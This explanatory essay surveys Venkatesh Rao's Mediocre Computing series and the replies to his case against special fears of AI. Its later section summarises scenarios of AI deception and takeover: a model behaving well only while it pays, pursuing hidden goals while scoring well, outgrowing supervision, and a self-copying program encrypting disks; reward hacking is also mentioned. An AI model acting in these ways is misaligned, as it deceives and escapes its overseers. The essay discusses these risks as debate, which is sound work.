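# Venkatesh Rao's Mediocre Computing series

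## What the series is and what it means by mediocre computing

Mediocre Computing is a series of essays on artificial intelligence (AI), cryptocurrency technology and robotics that the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao began in his Substack newsletter in December 2022. Rao argues that computers should be judged by whether they can get by in messy human settings, such as traffic, office work or writing, about as well as ordinary people do. He considers beating the best human players at chess or Go easier and less useful. He hoped the idea would lead to a single theory of several technologies that engineers treat separately, but he did not expect to supply the theory himself because he was, by his own account, "not even mediocre at computer science stuff".

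### The author and the essays

Rao did academic research from about 2000 to 2006 on multi-agent systems, in which many separate programs coordinate on a task. He wrote the blog Ribbonfarm, with guests, from 2007 to 2024, and published a book, *Tempo*, in 2011. He started the newsletter as Breaking Smart in 2015, renamed it Ribbonfarm Studio in 2019, and has published it as Contraptions since October 2024.

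The first essay of the series, *The Dawn of Mediocre Computing*, came out on 3 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Computing as an Infinite Game* followed later that month and widened the subject to robotics and the metaverse, Rao's umbrella term for virtual and augmented reality. In *The Mediocre Computing Trilemma*, of 10 February 2023, he set out what he sees as a forced choice among three properties of computing systems, and in *Courage in Computing*, of 18 March 2023, he defended mediocre computing against two rival outlooks. In the last main essay, *Massed Muddler Intelligence*, Rao predicts that ever larger single models will fail and proposes societies of AI agents in their place. He also discloses that Tenstorrent, a maker of AI chips, had been his client for three years. That essay can be dated to February 2024 because Bownds (2024), in *An agent-based vision for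 scaling modern AI*, posted excerpts on the 16th of that month and called it Rao's "most recent newsletter".

*The Dawn of Mediocre Computing* and *Massed Muddler Intelligence* are free. The other three are partly paywalled, so public discussion of them can draw only on their opening parts. Paywalls were normal for the newsletter at the time. According to *2023 Ribbonfarm Extended Universe Roundup* (Rao, 2023), about 70% of the newsletter was for subscribers only in 2023, and two thirds of that year's 45 issues were part of Mediocre Computing and one other series.

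When Rao took stock in *State of the Studio 2022*, he had written two parts of the series and added ten earlier essays as prequels. The series' home page, *Mediocre Computing*, links to four Ribbonfarm essays ("Blockchains Never Forget", "Bargaining with your Right Brain", "The Economics of Pricelessness" and "On the Design of Escaped Realities"), a 2018 talk called "Bloodcoin", and all of *Mediocratopia*, a separate run of posts on mediocrity that he began in 2019. In *State of the Studio 2022*, he also called the series probably his "most contrarian uphill battle", with crypto in a slump and AI at a peak, and thought the case for it would look better over ten years than over one season.

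### Realish domains

Rao began with language and money because huge numbers of middling people make a living by producing words or moving money, and because a new kind of software had arrived for each. Large language models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce text. The new software for money was the blockchain, a shared record of transactions that is kept by many computers and is very hard to alter. Cryptocurrencies depend on blockchains.

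Rao defines mediocre computing as computing that aims for "parity with mediocre human performance" in what he calls realish domains, where notions of excellence are ill-posed. Excellent computing aims to surpass the best humans in stylized, closed domains such as chess, where notions of excellence are well-posed. Chess has fixed rules, a result for each game, and a rating for every serious player. Writers have no ratings, and their nearest equivalent to a world championship is the Nobel Prize, which a committee awards subjectively. Rao jokingly said that ChatGPT had reached parity with David Brooks, the *New York Times* columnist he regards as the model of a middling writer, but the comparison also served as a serious benchmark. He put himself in the same band.

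The key term is "realish." A domain is realish if it is "sufficiently open, structured, gamified and resourced" that people can survive in it with a mediocre performance, judged by standards that people invented but cannot quite spell out, and with better odds than they would have in the wilderness. Rao explains this definition phrase by phrase.

An open domain is one that unexpected things can enter from outside. A child can run into the street in front of a car, but no new piece with unexpected powers can appear on a chessboard. A structured domain has laws, but they don't cover everything that can happen and nobody enforces them perfectly. Rao's example is grammar, which is weaker than the laws of physics and determines less than the rules of chess. A gamified domain has performance standards, rewards and rivals, but the activity is never only a contest. Rao thinks war is like this too.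 People judge generals through competing biographies and endless argument over who was a genius and who was lucky, rather than by chess-style ratings.

Rao thinks people often miss the word "resourced". Realish domains supply some of what one needs to survive, cheaply or for free. A self-driving car could not build itself a charging station in the wild, but on a modern country's roads, with their signs, charging points and repair shops, it might earn enough as a robotaxi to pay for its own power and upkeep. The standards it would have to meet there are vague, like "career success" or "getting rich". They drive behaviour, and people know roughly what they mean, but no one could define them as precisely as checkmate. Meeting them tolerably well is enough to survive. A chess player has to be exceptional to make a living from chess, but an average driver or office worker gets by, and lives about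 twice as long as a prehistoric ancestor did.

This wording of the definition builds in part of the conclusion. If a domain counts as realish only where a mediocre performance is enough to live on, then mediocre performance is enough there by definition, and the open question is which activities qualify. Opinion columns fit well. Driving fits less well, because crashes per mile is a clear measure on which any kind of driver can do better or worse.

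The definition also broadened as the series went on. By February 2023 Rao was describing mediocre computing as systems effective enough "to survive indefinitely in realish domains", a standard based on endurance rather than comparison with people. A month later he claimed it had been the dominant philosophy of computing since the beginning, guessed that 90% of all the code in successful use embodied it, and drew his examples from missile guidance and the programming language C. These examples fit the original wording poorly, since a missile is judged by whether it hits its target, not against an average person. By then he was contrasting mediocre computing with two styles he called wishful, instead of with excellent computing. Accelerationist computing is based on a wish for the world to be more exciting than it can be, and aligned computing on a wish for it to be safer than it can be. ("Aligned"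 refers to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.) Of the three versions of the definition, the one from December 2022 is the easiest to test, because it specifies both a level of performance and a kind of setting.

### Turing's mediocre brain

Rao's standard for mediocre computing is a machine that one cannot tell from a middling person. He takes it from a remark that Alan Turing apparently made in 1943 in the Bell Labs cafeteria in New York, which Andrew Hodges recounts in his biography of Turing. In a room full of junior executives, Turing loudly announced that he had no interest in developing a powerful brain. He wanted "just a mediocre brain", something like the president of AT&T. Rao calls this the original form of the Turing test, but that is a loose description, since Turing did not propose the test until 1950. In that test, a judge tries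 to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Rao also grants that Turing was arguably trying to provoke the management.

Mediocre performance in realish domains is harder for computers than world-class chess because these domains are open-ended. Rao (2018), in *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre*, describes two ways in which computers had overtaken people, both of which depend on a tight boundary around the task. If the task is simple enough, programmers write out the rules. If it is closed but has too many possibilities for that, they add computing power and let the program learn patterns. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by playing against itself, without using any human games. Neither approach works so well when surprises come in from outside and nobody agrees on how to keep score. Realish domains present what Rao calls human-complete problems, such as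 earning a living, where the standard for success is low but nearly any human ability may be needed.

From this he concludes that mediocre computing belongs to "a whole higher category of hardness", and he connects the claim with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. He presents this as a sincere belief and does not try to prove it. The timing is awkward, because Rao had written in 2018 that people still had an edge at being mediocre, and the essay that makes the claim about hardness also announces that a machine has just achieved mediocrity in writing. He adds that language and money had yielded to computing "incompletely, imperfectly, and unreliably". He printed four of ChatGPT's answers at the end of the essay, including their glaring errors, and judged them close to what he would have written as a first draft. By September 2026 he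 had made AI assistance the default for the whole newsletter because, he said, his writing had always been at least as sloppy as the machine's.

### Resistance to optimization

The idea began in the 2018 essay. Rao wanted to show that an arms race between human and machine intelligence is a badly framed notion, and he suggested that people will thrive among AIs by being more mediocre than the AIs are. He uses "mediocrity" to mean an attitude to all scales, a reluctance to specialise fully in whatever the surroundings currently reward. Middling scores are a side effect of that attitude. He thought Turing's joke went wrong by treating mediocrity as a point on a scale, like an average.

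Rao starts from Donald Knuth's programming maxim that premature optimization is the root of all evil, and defines mediocrity as resistance to optimization under conditions where optimization is always premature. These conditions hold in an infinite game, the philosopher James Carse's term for an activity whose aim is to keep playing, not to win. Resisting optimization helps when the surroundings change, which Rao illustrates mainly with the dinosaurs. The great predators were excellent dinosaurs, but they died out after the asteroid struck. Some mid-sized gliding dinosaurs, unremarkable as dinosaurs and poor as birds, survived and gave rise to the birds. Their weak wings were slack in the design that became useful, without any foresight, once the environment changed.

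Rao also gives an early version of the later definitions here. Soft mediocrity is that of a weak chess player, who plays neither excellent nor error-free chess although both are possible. Hard mediocrity occurs in work so open and messy that the ideas of excellence and freedom from error don't apply. His examples are account executives and television producers, whose jobs he says can only be done in a mediocre way.

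Rao distinguishes mediocrity from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. A satisficer knows the standard and accepts it, while a mediocre performer is indifferent to all the requirements, does what takes least effort, and, by breaking some of them, learns which ones anybody enforces. Rao, a strict vegetarian, uses restaurants as an example. A good restaurant satisfices by finding out what he won't eat, leaving it out, and correcting its mistakes. A mediocre one leaves out the slice of meat, which he would see and send back, but makes the soup with chicken stock. The soup fails Simon's standard, but it passes under the standard of *chalta hai*, a Hindi phrase Rao grew up with that means roughly "it will do", as long as no one notices.

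Mediocrity is closer to satisficing than Rao suggests. He partly concedes this when he writes that one could call mediocrity satisficing against the constraints one expects others to enforce, though he thinks this makes it sound too deliberate. The soup example is also less appealing from the diner's point of view, and Rao acknowledges that this sort of mediocrity depends on one party knowing more than the other. He extends the idea to computers and counts reward hacking as mediocrity. In reward hacking, an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

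### The averaging game

The second "mediocre" in the 2018 title comes from a game that Rao half remembers from Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas*. The player with the middle score wins each round. The player with the middle number of round wins then wins the game, so a player who wins the most rounds loses. Rao's example uses made-up scores for three players over six rounds.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Middle score | Winner in Rao's tally |
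|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Bob | Bob |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | Alice | Alice |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Alice | Bob |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Charlie | Charlie |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Alice | Charlie |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | Charlie | Charlie |

He counts one win for Alice, two for Bob and three for Charlie, and declares Bob the overall winner. Two of the rounds are wrong. In round 3 Alice's 3 lies between Bob's 2 and Charlie's 5, and in round 5 her 6 lies between Charlie's 5 and Bob's 9. The correct count is three for Alice, two for Charlie and one for Bob, so Charlie wins. (Giving each round to the score nearest the arithmetic mean produces the same count.)

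The slip doesn't affect the argument. The player who is best at being middling is now Alice instead of Charlie, but she still loses to someone who was only middling at it. Rao's moral is that mediocrity has to resist even its own optimization, since anyone who perfected it would have another specialism, as vulnerable to the next change as any other. The game illustrates this but isn't evidence for it, because its rules stipulate that the middle wins, and whether that is true of the world is the point in dispute.

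Some of his readers doubted that it does. One, signing as Jay, replied under the essay that natural selection in a stable environment pushes a population towards full optimization, because the inefficiency of mediocrity hurts more than its adaptability helps. On this view, mediocrity is a bet that the environment will change. Another, Blissex, added that the speed of change matters, because specialists wipe out generalists in the short run, even if change may wipe out the specialists in the long run. Years later, a reader commenting on Rao (2024), in *Mediocratopia*, made the opposite objection, that mediocrity is the only true optimization, because people who maximize one thing do it by leaving the rest out of their model.

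That last complaint is largely about words. Jay's and Blissex's complaint is harder to answer. Rao's definition allows for it in a sense, since it confines mediocrity to conditions where optimization is always premature. But he has to show that the settings he cares about meet those conditions, and that they change before the specialists have taken everything. The dinosaurs don't help him much here, because the large ones dominated the land for more than a hundred million years before the asteroid came.

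## One theory for language models, blockchains and robots

Rao hoped for a single theory of computing with AI and crypto as its two halves. He suspected that they are "mathematical evil twins of sorts", each deeply incomplete without the other, and he compared joining them to unifying relativity and quantum mechanics. He thinks large language models are the right way for software to take over language, and blockchains the right way for it to take over money. Language and money are part of so much of what people do in realish domains that a theory covering both would probably cover all of mediocre computing.

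Rao wanted to find a mathematical connection between AI and crypto, rather than products that combine them, though he thought entrepreneurs should try such products. He promised an inventory of hints in a later essay and gave two examples. AI can generate deepfakes, which are convincing fake pictures or recordings of real people, and cryptographic techniques can authenticate genuine pictures and recordings. Crypto also attracts scammers and hackers, and machine learning can audit crypto code for the weaknesses they exploit.

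These examples show that each technology can help with a problem the other has, but not that they share a foundation. The first doesn't need a blockchain. A digital signature, which cryptographers worked out how to make in the 1970s, shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. A program that audits crypto code can audit other code too. The comparison with physics also overstates the similarity. Relativity and quantum mechanics are both exact theories, and physicists know where they conflict, but Rao names no conflict between a language model and a blockchain that a deeper theory would have to resolve. He admits how little he has worked out, and hopes his wrong answers will annoy "better minds" into looking for the right ones.

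### Do AI agents need crypto?

A practical version of the claim is easier to check. If AI is incomplete without crypto, then AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, should use blockchains when they need to make payments or prove their identity.

In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software buy things from other software. A program requests data from a web service and receives a price. It then repeats the request with a signed authorization for the payment. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. The payment is nearly always in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

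*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The running total was about 1,500 in mid-2025 and had passed 138 million a little over a year later. Over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. Payments this small are a real opening for crypto because the card processor Stripe charges 30 cents plus 2.9% on a standard US online payment, as *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

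However, most of these payments don't look like purchases. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days ending in June 2026. They checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's group of linked wallets. In 21% of payments it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets in one linked group, which might be faked traffic or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. The other 15% may or may not be real purchases. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name. Faking activity costs the faker almost nothing because facilitators cover the fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

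Even a genuine purchase may not come from an agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, removed self-payments and other suspicious flows from $52.7 million of x402 payments on three blockchains. Agents seemed to account for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. This may undercount agents, because Hodge assumes that a true agent pays varying prices, so an agent that repeatedly buys one service would look like a script. But even all $25.6 million would be a small sum for a machine economy.

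Much the same has happened with identity. The ERC-8004 standard, launched in January 2026, gives an agent an entry in a public blockchain register where others can leave reviews. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 entries by August. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 170,000 or so, on three blockchains, and found that only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file listing at least one service. It also flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers as coordinated fakes.

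Crypto can still be useful to agents. The foundation behind x402 has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, and cards handle very small payments badly. But OpenAI and Stripe have a rival standard that lets people buy from merchants inside a chat with an AI assistant. Most of what agents do involves no payment, so they don't appear to be incomplete without crypto.

### Experience on loan

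Rao's account of AI is older than the series. In *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*, published on 11 May 2021, he argues that people should think about AI in terms of time instead of intelligence. He later gave a guest lecture based on the essay, which he recounts in *Superhistory Redux* (Rao, 2021).

The theory begins with a lesson from a 2009 Google paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, that simple algorithms with more data beat complex algorithms with less. Data became plentiful once storage was so cheap that keeping everything cost less than deciding what to do with it, and machine learning supplied the simple algorithms. Rao guesses that one line of code in a modern image-recognition system does the work of 100 or 1,000 lines in an old-fashioned one. The code can be short because it only digests the data, and the resulting digest contains the system's knowledge.

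Training, which produces the digest, takes the most powerful computers available, but a phone can often handle inference, the engineers' term for using the trained model. So one person with a cheap device can draw on experience that only huge machines could have accumulated.

A language model can pool the raw data of any number of lives, which people cannot do for one another. Someone who learns from Rao's essay gets his conclusions, which reflect his limits, but not the experiences behind them. "You can't think with two-human-lives worth of data," he writes. Rao counts the data a user gains from a model as extra years. At 46, he thought that with the right writing assistant he would in effect be writing like a man of 1,046.

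Rao's main example is Magnus Carlsen, who beat Viswanathan Anand at chess in 2013 despite being 21 years younger. Rao, who doesn't play, gathered from the commentary that Carlsen's style was somewhat machine-like and that he pressed on in positions where human tradition would suggest conceding. Rao attributes this to a childhood spent with chess programs. A "centaur" in chess is a team of a human and a computer, and Rao calls Carlsen a latent centaur because he had already absorbed the computer's contribution before the game. He suggests that Carlsen may really be 200 years old, and that whoever unseats him will be 2,000. He admits that he made these ages up for effect and that their meaning is unclear, but he thinks someone could devise a systematic way to estimate them.

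His other numbers need the same caution. He supposes that the average person adds about five minutes of new information to the human record, and that all of history comes to perhaps tens of thousands of years' worth. But demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have been born, and five minutes each would make about a million years.

The argument is also hard to apply to language models. The contrast between pooled raw experience and handed-down conclusions suits AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from its own games, and fleets of cars that share sensor data. But language models train on text, which consists largely of conclusions that people chose to write down. Rao expects AI to outgrow its reliance on such text, along with the human biases it picks up. He predicts that somebody will turn hiring into a game that an AI can play against itself, and that the AI will then stop copying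 biased interviewers. This is hard to reconcile with the series the essay now belongs to, which treats workplaces as realish domains, where nobody can say exactly what winning is.

### Is using a model still cheap?

When Rao wrote about superhistory, a language model answered a question straight away. Reasoning models now work through many intermediate steps first, and agents can run for hours, so the premise that using a model takes little computation needs re-examining.

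In one sense it holds better than ever. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks and found that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year.

But users move to stronger models and set them longer tasks. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing too. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) compares that growth in the capacity to run agents with growth of 2.6 times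 in raw computing power. These figures describe what the chips could do, not how much people used them. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

Borrowing a fixed amount of machine experience therefore gets cheaper every quarter, while total spending on it keeps rising. Rao's digest that fits on a personal device describes modest models better than the best ones, which run in data centres on terms their owners set. His chess example still holds, because someone who has learned from a machine can use what they learned without a computer.

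### The trilemma

Rao's most definite claim about AI and crypto together is about secrets. He argues that mediocre computing can have only two of three properties, which he calls forgivability, unguessability and permissionlessness. The argument rests on one premise about each technology. For crypto, the premise is "not your keys, not your data", meaning that people must either lock their data with a cryptographic key or assume it is public, because social conventions about privacy no longer protect it. For AI, it is that companies can scrape and learn from all public data without permission, create a great deal of value with it, and expect forgiveness later.

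Rao thinks that, as a result, either individuals are strong and groups are weak, or the reverse. He also thinks these constraints are so fundamental to the technologies that they will reshape human relations regardless of what people want.

US courts have since tested the premise about AI. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The same week, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had made the wrong arguments. He added that such training would be illegal in many circumstances.

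Rao described roughly this sequence of scraping first and settling later, and Anthropic could afford it. But forgiveness cost money and was only partial. Judges made it depend on how a company had obtained its copies, and they did so by applying copyright law much older than language models. That counts against Rao's idea that the technology would set the terms.

### Robots and robotaxis

In *Can Robots Yearn For Phantom Limbs?* (April 2022), Rao argues that in 500 years the interesting thing about robots will be what they sense, more than how they move or grasp. A rooted, plant-like machine might therefore deserve to be called a robot more than a crude walking one. He calls everything a body can do in a given place its "kinesthetic envelope", which for a monkey is much bigger in a forest than in a car park. This and what the body can sense together make up the "body envelope", a map the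 mind keeps of its own body and updates as things change. The map can be wrong, as in amputees who still feel a missing limb.

Simple robots have hardly any such map. If someone programs one to drive in a square, then picks it up halfway and turns it round, it keeps driving without detecting the change. A more sophisticated robot would detect that it had lost a leg and act to get it back. Rao calls this caring, because the robot would be dividing the world into parts it protects and parts it doesn't. He also connects it with having experiences.

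The essay connects to mediocre computing through a comparison of hands and spanners. A spanner turns one size of nut with great force, while a hand can turn almost anything, but weakly. Rao wants robots to be like hands, able to cope with surroundings that nobody has arranged for them. Self-driving cars disappoint him because they rely on signs, lanes and driving conventions, and he calls them a cul-de-sac. These aids turn part of a hard physical problem into something more like learning a language: "Instead of driving on the territory, you drive on the map". This is the best reason he gives for treating robots and language models together, because it identifies learned convention as something they share and implies that robots will succeed first where conventions are strong.

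Eight months later, the robotaxi had become Rao's model of a machine that could survive in a realish domain by paying for its own power and upkeep. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had reached 250,000 paid robotaxi rides a week by the spring of 2025. It is less clear whether the cars support themselves, because Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of other ventures, which as a group lost more than a billion dollars in every quarter of that year. But Rao asked only that a car cover its running costs, not its purchase price or the research behind it, and a busy robotaxi might well do that.

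### A shared description

In *Computing as an Infinite Game*, Rao thinks AI, crypto, robotics and the metaverse are linked because each is unbounded in at least one direction. A blockchain produces a history that people assume will go on indefinitely. Deep learning, the method behind language models, is a memory that keeps accumulating and accepts unconstrained inputs. Robots and virtual worlds put a computer in surroundings that can change in arbitrary ways, not just through typed input. Rao argues that effective computing in these conditions aims to continue the game, and that mediocrity is the rational response to a game without an end.

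A sceptic can reply that "unbounded" means something different each time. For a blockchain it refers to the length of a record, for deep learning mostly to the variety of inputs, and for a robot to what might happen around it. Some of the descriptions are also imprecise. Most trained models stop learning when training ends, so the memory that grows indefinitely is that of a succession of models, not of any one model. The rules for adding to a blockchain are about as closed as those of chess. And plenty of ordinary software, such as an email server, is meant to run forever on inputs that nobody can list in advance. Rao might accept this last point, since he later guessed that 90% of successful code embodies mediocre computing, but then the theory would no longer single out the four technologies it was meant to unite.

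The metaverse gives the theory the least support. Meta, which renamed itself after the idea in 2021, lost $17.7 billion on its virtual and augmented reality division in 2024. Commercial failure doesn't refute a claim about unbounded surroundings, but Rao's theory gave no reason to expect language models to spread so much faster than headsets.

A theory of these technologies would have to let someone use a result about one to learn something new about another. When Rao asked ChatGPT in 2022 what mathematics blockchains and machine learning have in common, it listed probability, optimization and linear algebra, which most of engineering uses. The trilemma comes closest to a theory because it rules out having all three of its properties at once. If those properties were defined exactly, a single working system with all three would refute it.

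## Rao's case against special fears of AI, and the replies

Rao thinks of a trained model as a store of experience, which he calls superhistory, and he sees nothing in that idea that calls for a new kind of fear. He explained why in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an August 2022 essay that he counts as part of the series. Hyperanthropomorphism is his word for crediting AI with "super" versions of traits that people barely understand in themselves, such as sentience, intentionality and general intelligence. He cannot empathize with people who have a special fear of AI, and he takes their fear about as seriously as a fear of ghosts or hell.

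### The argument from experience

His case runs roughly as follows:

1. AI brings ordinary engineering risks, which ordinary risk management can handle.
2. A special fear makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the AI, and if its experience also gives it "an enhanced entanglement with reality relative to our own".
3. A thing comes to have experience by meeting a coherent world, which it can divide into itself and everything else.
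4. The text and pictures on the internet don't add up to a coherent world.
5. So there is nothing it is like to be a model trained on them, and special fears of such models are meaningless.

Under the first premise, an ordinary risk can be enormous, as long as it isn't new in kind. Rao's examples include misread X-rays, a bad software update that disables whole fleets of Teslas, trading losses in the billions, and killer drones. He also includes nuclear weapons, which he says can end the world.

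The second premise borrows a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao assumes that there is something it is like to be any animal at least as complex as a salamander. He thinks people who fear AI skip this condition and go straight to "super". They see that a Go program looks more moves ahead than a person can, call that more intelligence, and extrapolate to a godlike intelligence. Rao replies that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead. This is the better half of his argument, and it doesn't depend on experience. A rise in one measurable ability doesn't show that some general trait behind it is rising too.

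Rao allows that machines might have experience. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with circuits that do the same job, and finds no good reason to think that experience must disappear along the way, or that it couldn't. He grants for the sake of argument that a computer might have a salamander's sort of experience, so his argument depends on what the computer learns from. A baby sees its hands in three dimensions, distant hills as nearly flat and the stars as completely flat, and this regular structure helps it work out where its own body ends. Rao regards the internet as a junk heap of recordings and remarks, so he thinks a model trained on it could at best have something like a dream, with a sense of time but none of space or distance.

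Rao was wrong about space, at least about what models learn. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, which had learned only from text. Rao inferred that models lack experience partly from their lack of spatial structure. Llama 2 has some of that structure, though this doesn't necessarily mean it experiences distance.

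Rao also describes how a special fear of AI could become reasonable. Someone would have to build an AI with a definite location and a body it tried to protect, and train it on vast amounts of structured sensory data until it had a self. If its abilities then surpassed human ones, alignment might become a problem distinct from ordinary engineering. He thinks this is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

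That seems too low even on his own terms. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, which had no body and only played Go against itself. If a Go board is enough of a world, a computer on which an agent writes code, runs it and sees it fail might be enough too. Developers now train agents in settings like that.

### Harm without experience

The main objection is to the second premise. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they feel anything while playing. Safety researchers worry about systems that choose actions for their expected results and keep finding ways around obstacles, including people who try to stop them. Rao assumes that only something with experience could have the relevant kind of intelligence or intentions, but he doesn't show that this sort of planning requires experience.

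ukc10014 (2022) made this objection at length in *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people concerned about AI risk have long debated it. The writer asked whether a model that knew the world only through text could understand that a worker had died, log on to a florist's website and send flowers to the family with its owner's credit card, and whether it would need experience to do so. This was a thought experiment in 2022. Current agents can easily carry out such an errand, but the question of what it is like to be them is still as open as it was then.

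ukc10014 also points to two scenarios from 2022 that make no use of consciousness. In Ajeya Cotra's, a company trains one model on many kinds of task and rewards it when people approve of the results. Because the tasks are so varied, the model learns to plan far ahead and to predict what its trainers will think, and it may then behave well only for as long as that pays. Richard Ngo's has three stages. A model first learns internal goals that go along with high reward, then learns enough about its own situation to pursue those goals while still scoring well, and finally becomes too capable for people to supervise. Either scenario could be wrong, but neither is wrong for the reason Rao gives.

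Rao aimed his essay at informal talk about AI, which he estimated made up about 90% of the popular discussion. His complaint may well be fair for much of that talk, but it doesn't apply to the researchers who had already restated the worry in terms of training and behaviour.

### Three questions from Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who admitted he had skimmed the essay, thought its ending undermined its argument. If only an AI trained in a body can become a powerful agent, he argued, then people will eventually train one in a body. He asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it couldn't. Another reader copied the question into the newsletter's comments. Byrnes rejected the first option because "never" is a long time, the second because nobody has solved alignment, and the third because engineers will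 eventually be able to run something like the mathematician John von Neumann's brain at 100 times the speed, in as many copies as they like.

Rao replied that each step on this path was massively unlikely, though he granted the point about "never". His main answer was close to the third option. He thought an AI with full experience of the world would automatically have properties that made it a normal engineering risk, and that aligning it would at most be like "aligning" with sharks or the virus that causes Covid. He didn't think 100 times as much computation would make an agent 100 times as effective, because the hard part is dealing with reality. He suspected that returns to intelligence level off and that people are already near the ceiling, which might be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

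The virus is an awkward example for Rao, because it has no plans and presumably no experience, yet it killed millions of people despite everything ordinary risk management could do. The evolutionary argument is also weak, since a brain, unlike a data centre, has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. But evidence could settle the claim about a ceiling, and it would matter a great deal if it were true. Rao's essay would have been stronger if he had built it on this claim instead of on experience.

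Another commenter objected that the difficulty of recruiting conspirators without getting caught, rather than a lack of raw intelligence, stops a person from taking over a government. A program that can copy itself wouldn't need recruits, the commenter argued, and even one no smarter than a good hacker might encrypt most of the world's hard disks. Rao replied that all of this belonged to the same history as meltdowns and chemical leaks. He thought further debate would be about as useful as one between creationists and evolutionists, and was content to let history show who was right.

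### What counts as normal engineering

Much of the argument depends on what "normal" means. ukc10014 examined Rao's examples and found that they have little in common. Bridges mostly fall down one at a time, for reasons engineers understand, carmakers recall cars with faulty steering, and nuclear weapons do not pick their own targets. None of these examples involves software that tries to deceive its users.

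The closest match is trading algorithms, and ukc10014 had worked in financial markets for 18 years. Even senior managers often can't see how a trading firm reaches its decisions. Contracts and loans tie firms together, so one failure spreads to others in ways nobody expected, as in 2008. Bonuses reward people for hitting a target by whatever means. A world full of AI agents could have all these features, with the added problem that copies of one model might cooperate easily.

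Normal engineering also relies on fixing designs after they fail, but the first badly misaligned AI might be in use in so many places that nobody could undo the damage. As with Covid, experts and governments might also have to act while still arguing about whether there was a danger. These problems would make the risk unusually hard to manage, but they don't prove that it belongs in a separate category. Rao's normal category already includes the end of the world, so it matters less whether the risk is called normal than whether people can learn from failures small enough to survive.

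### Aligned and accelerationist computing

Rao gave a qualified yes to that seven months later in *Courage in Computing*. He attributes courage to a system's design rather than to its programmers. A courageous system is designed on the assumption that dangerous things will happen, and it leaves room for them. Rao opens with a possibly apocryphal story that the programming language Ada had no clear way to end a program because its designers meant it for missiles, and the program would end when the missile blew up. He argues that tools get less safe as they get closer to the hardware, so assembly language is more dangerous than C, C than Rust, and Rust than Ruby. Designers at the lower levels won't give up performance for safety.

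Rao calls aligned computing, the wish for a safer world than is possible, "basically Luddism rebottled", and accelerationist computing, the wish for a more exciting one, intoxicated neo-paganism. The first wants technology to preserve human life as it is and the second wants it to transform human life magnificently, but he thinks both wrongly assume that people will stay at the centre. Mediocre computing aims instead for what he calls evolvability, in which better systems emerge by trial and error from the failures of worse ones.

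Not all of Rao's examples support his case. He cites Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, for the view that Rust's promise of safety with speed is partly wishful. He also places the kernel, the core of an operating system, among the things too close to the hardware for illusions of safety that use a lot of computing resources. But in December 2022, three months before the essay, Torvalds had released a version of the Linux kernel with initial support for Rust.

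Rao then claims that little code embodies either wishful philosophy, and that they seldom get beyond art projects and design fictions. ChatGPT, which he took as the dawn of mediocre computing, is a large counterexample, because it was also the most successful aligned software released up to then. OpenAI had earlier paid people to write sample answers and to rank the answers its language model gave. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted the language model to give answers that the second model would score highly. In January 2022 it announced the method under the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. It reported that raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure to make ChatGPT.

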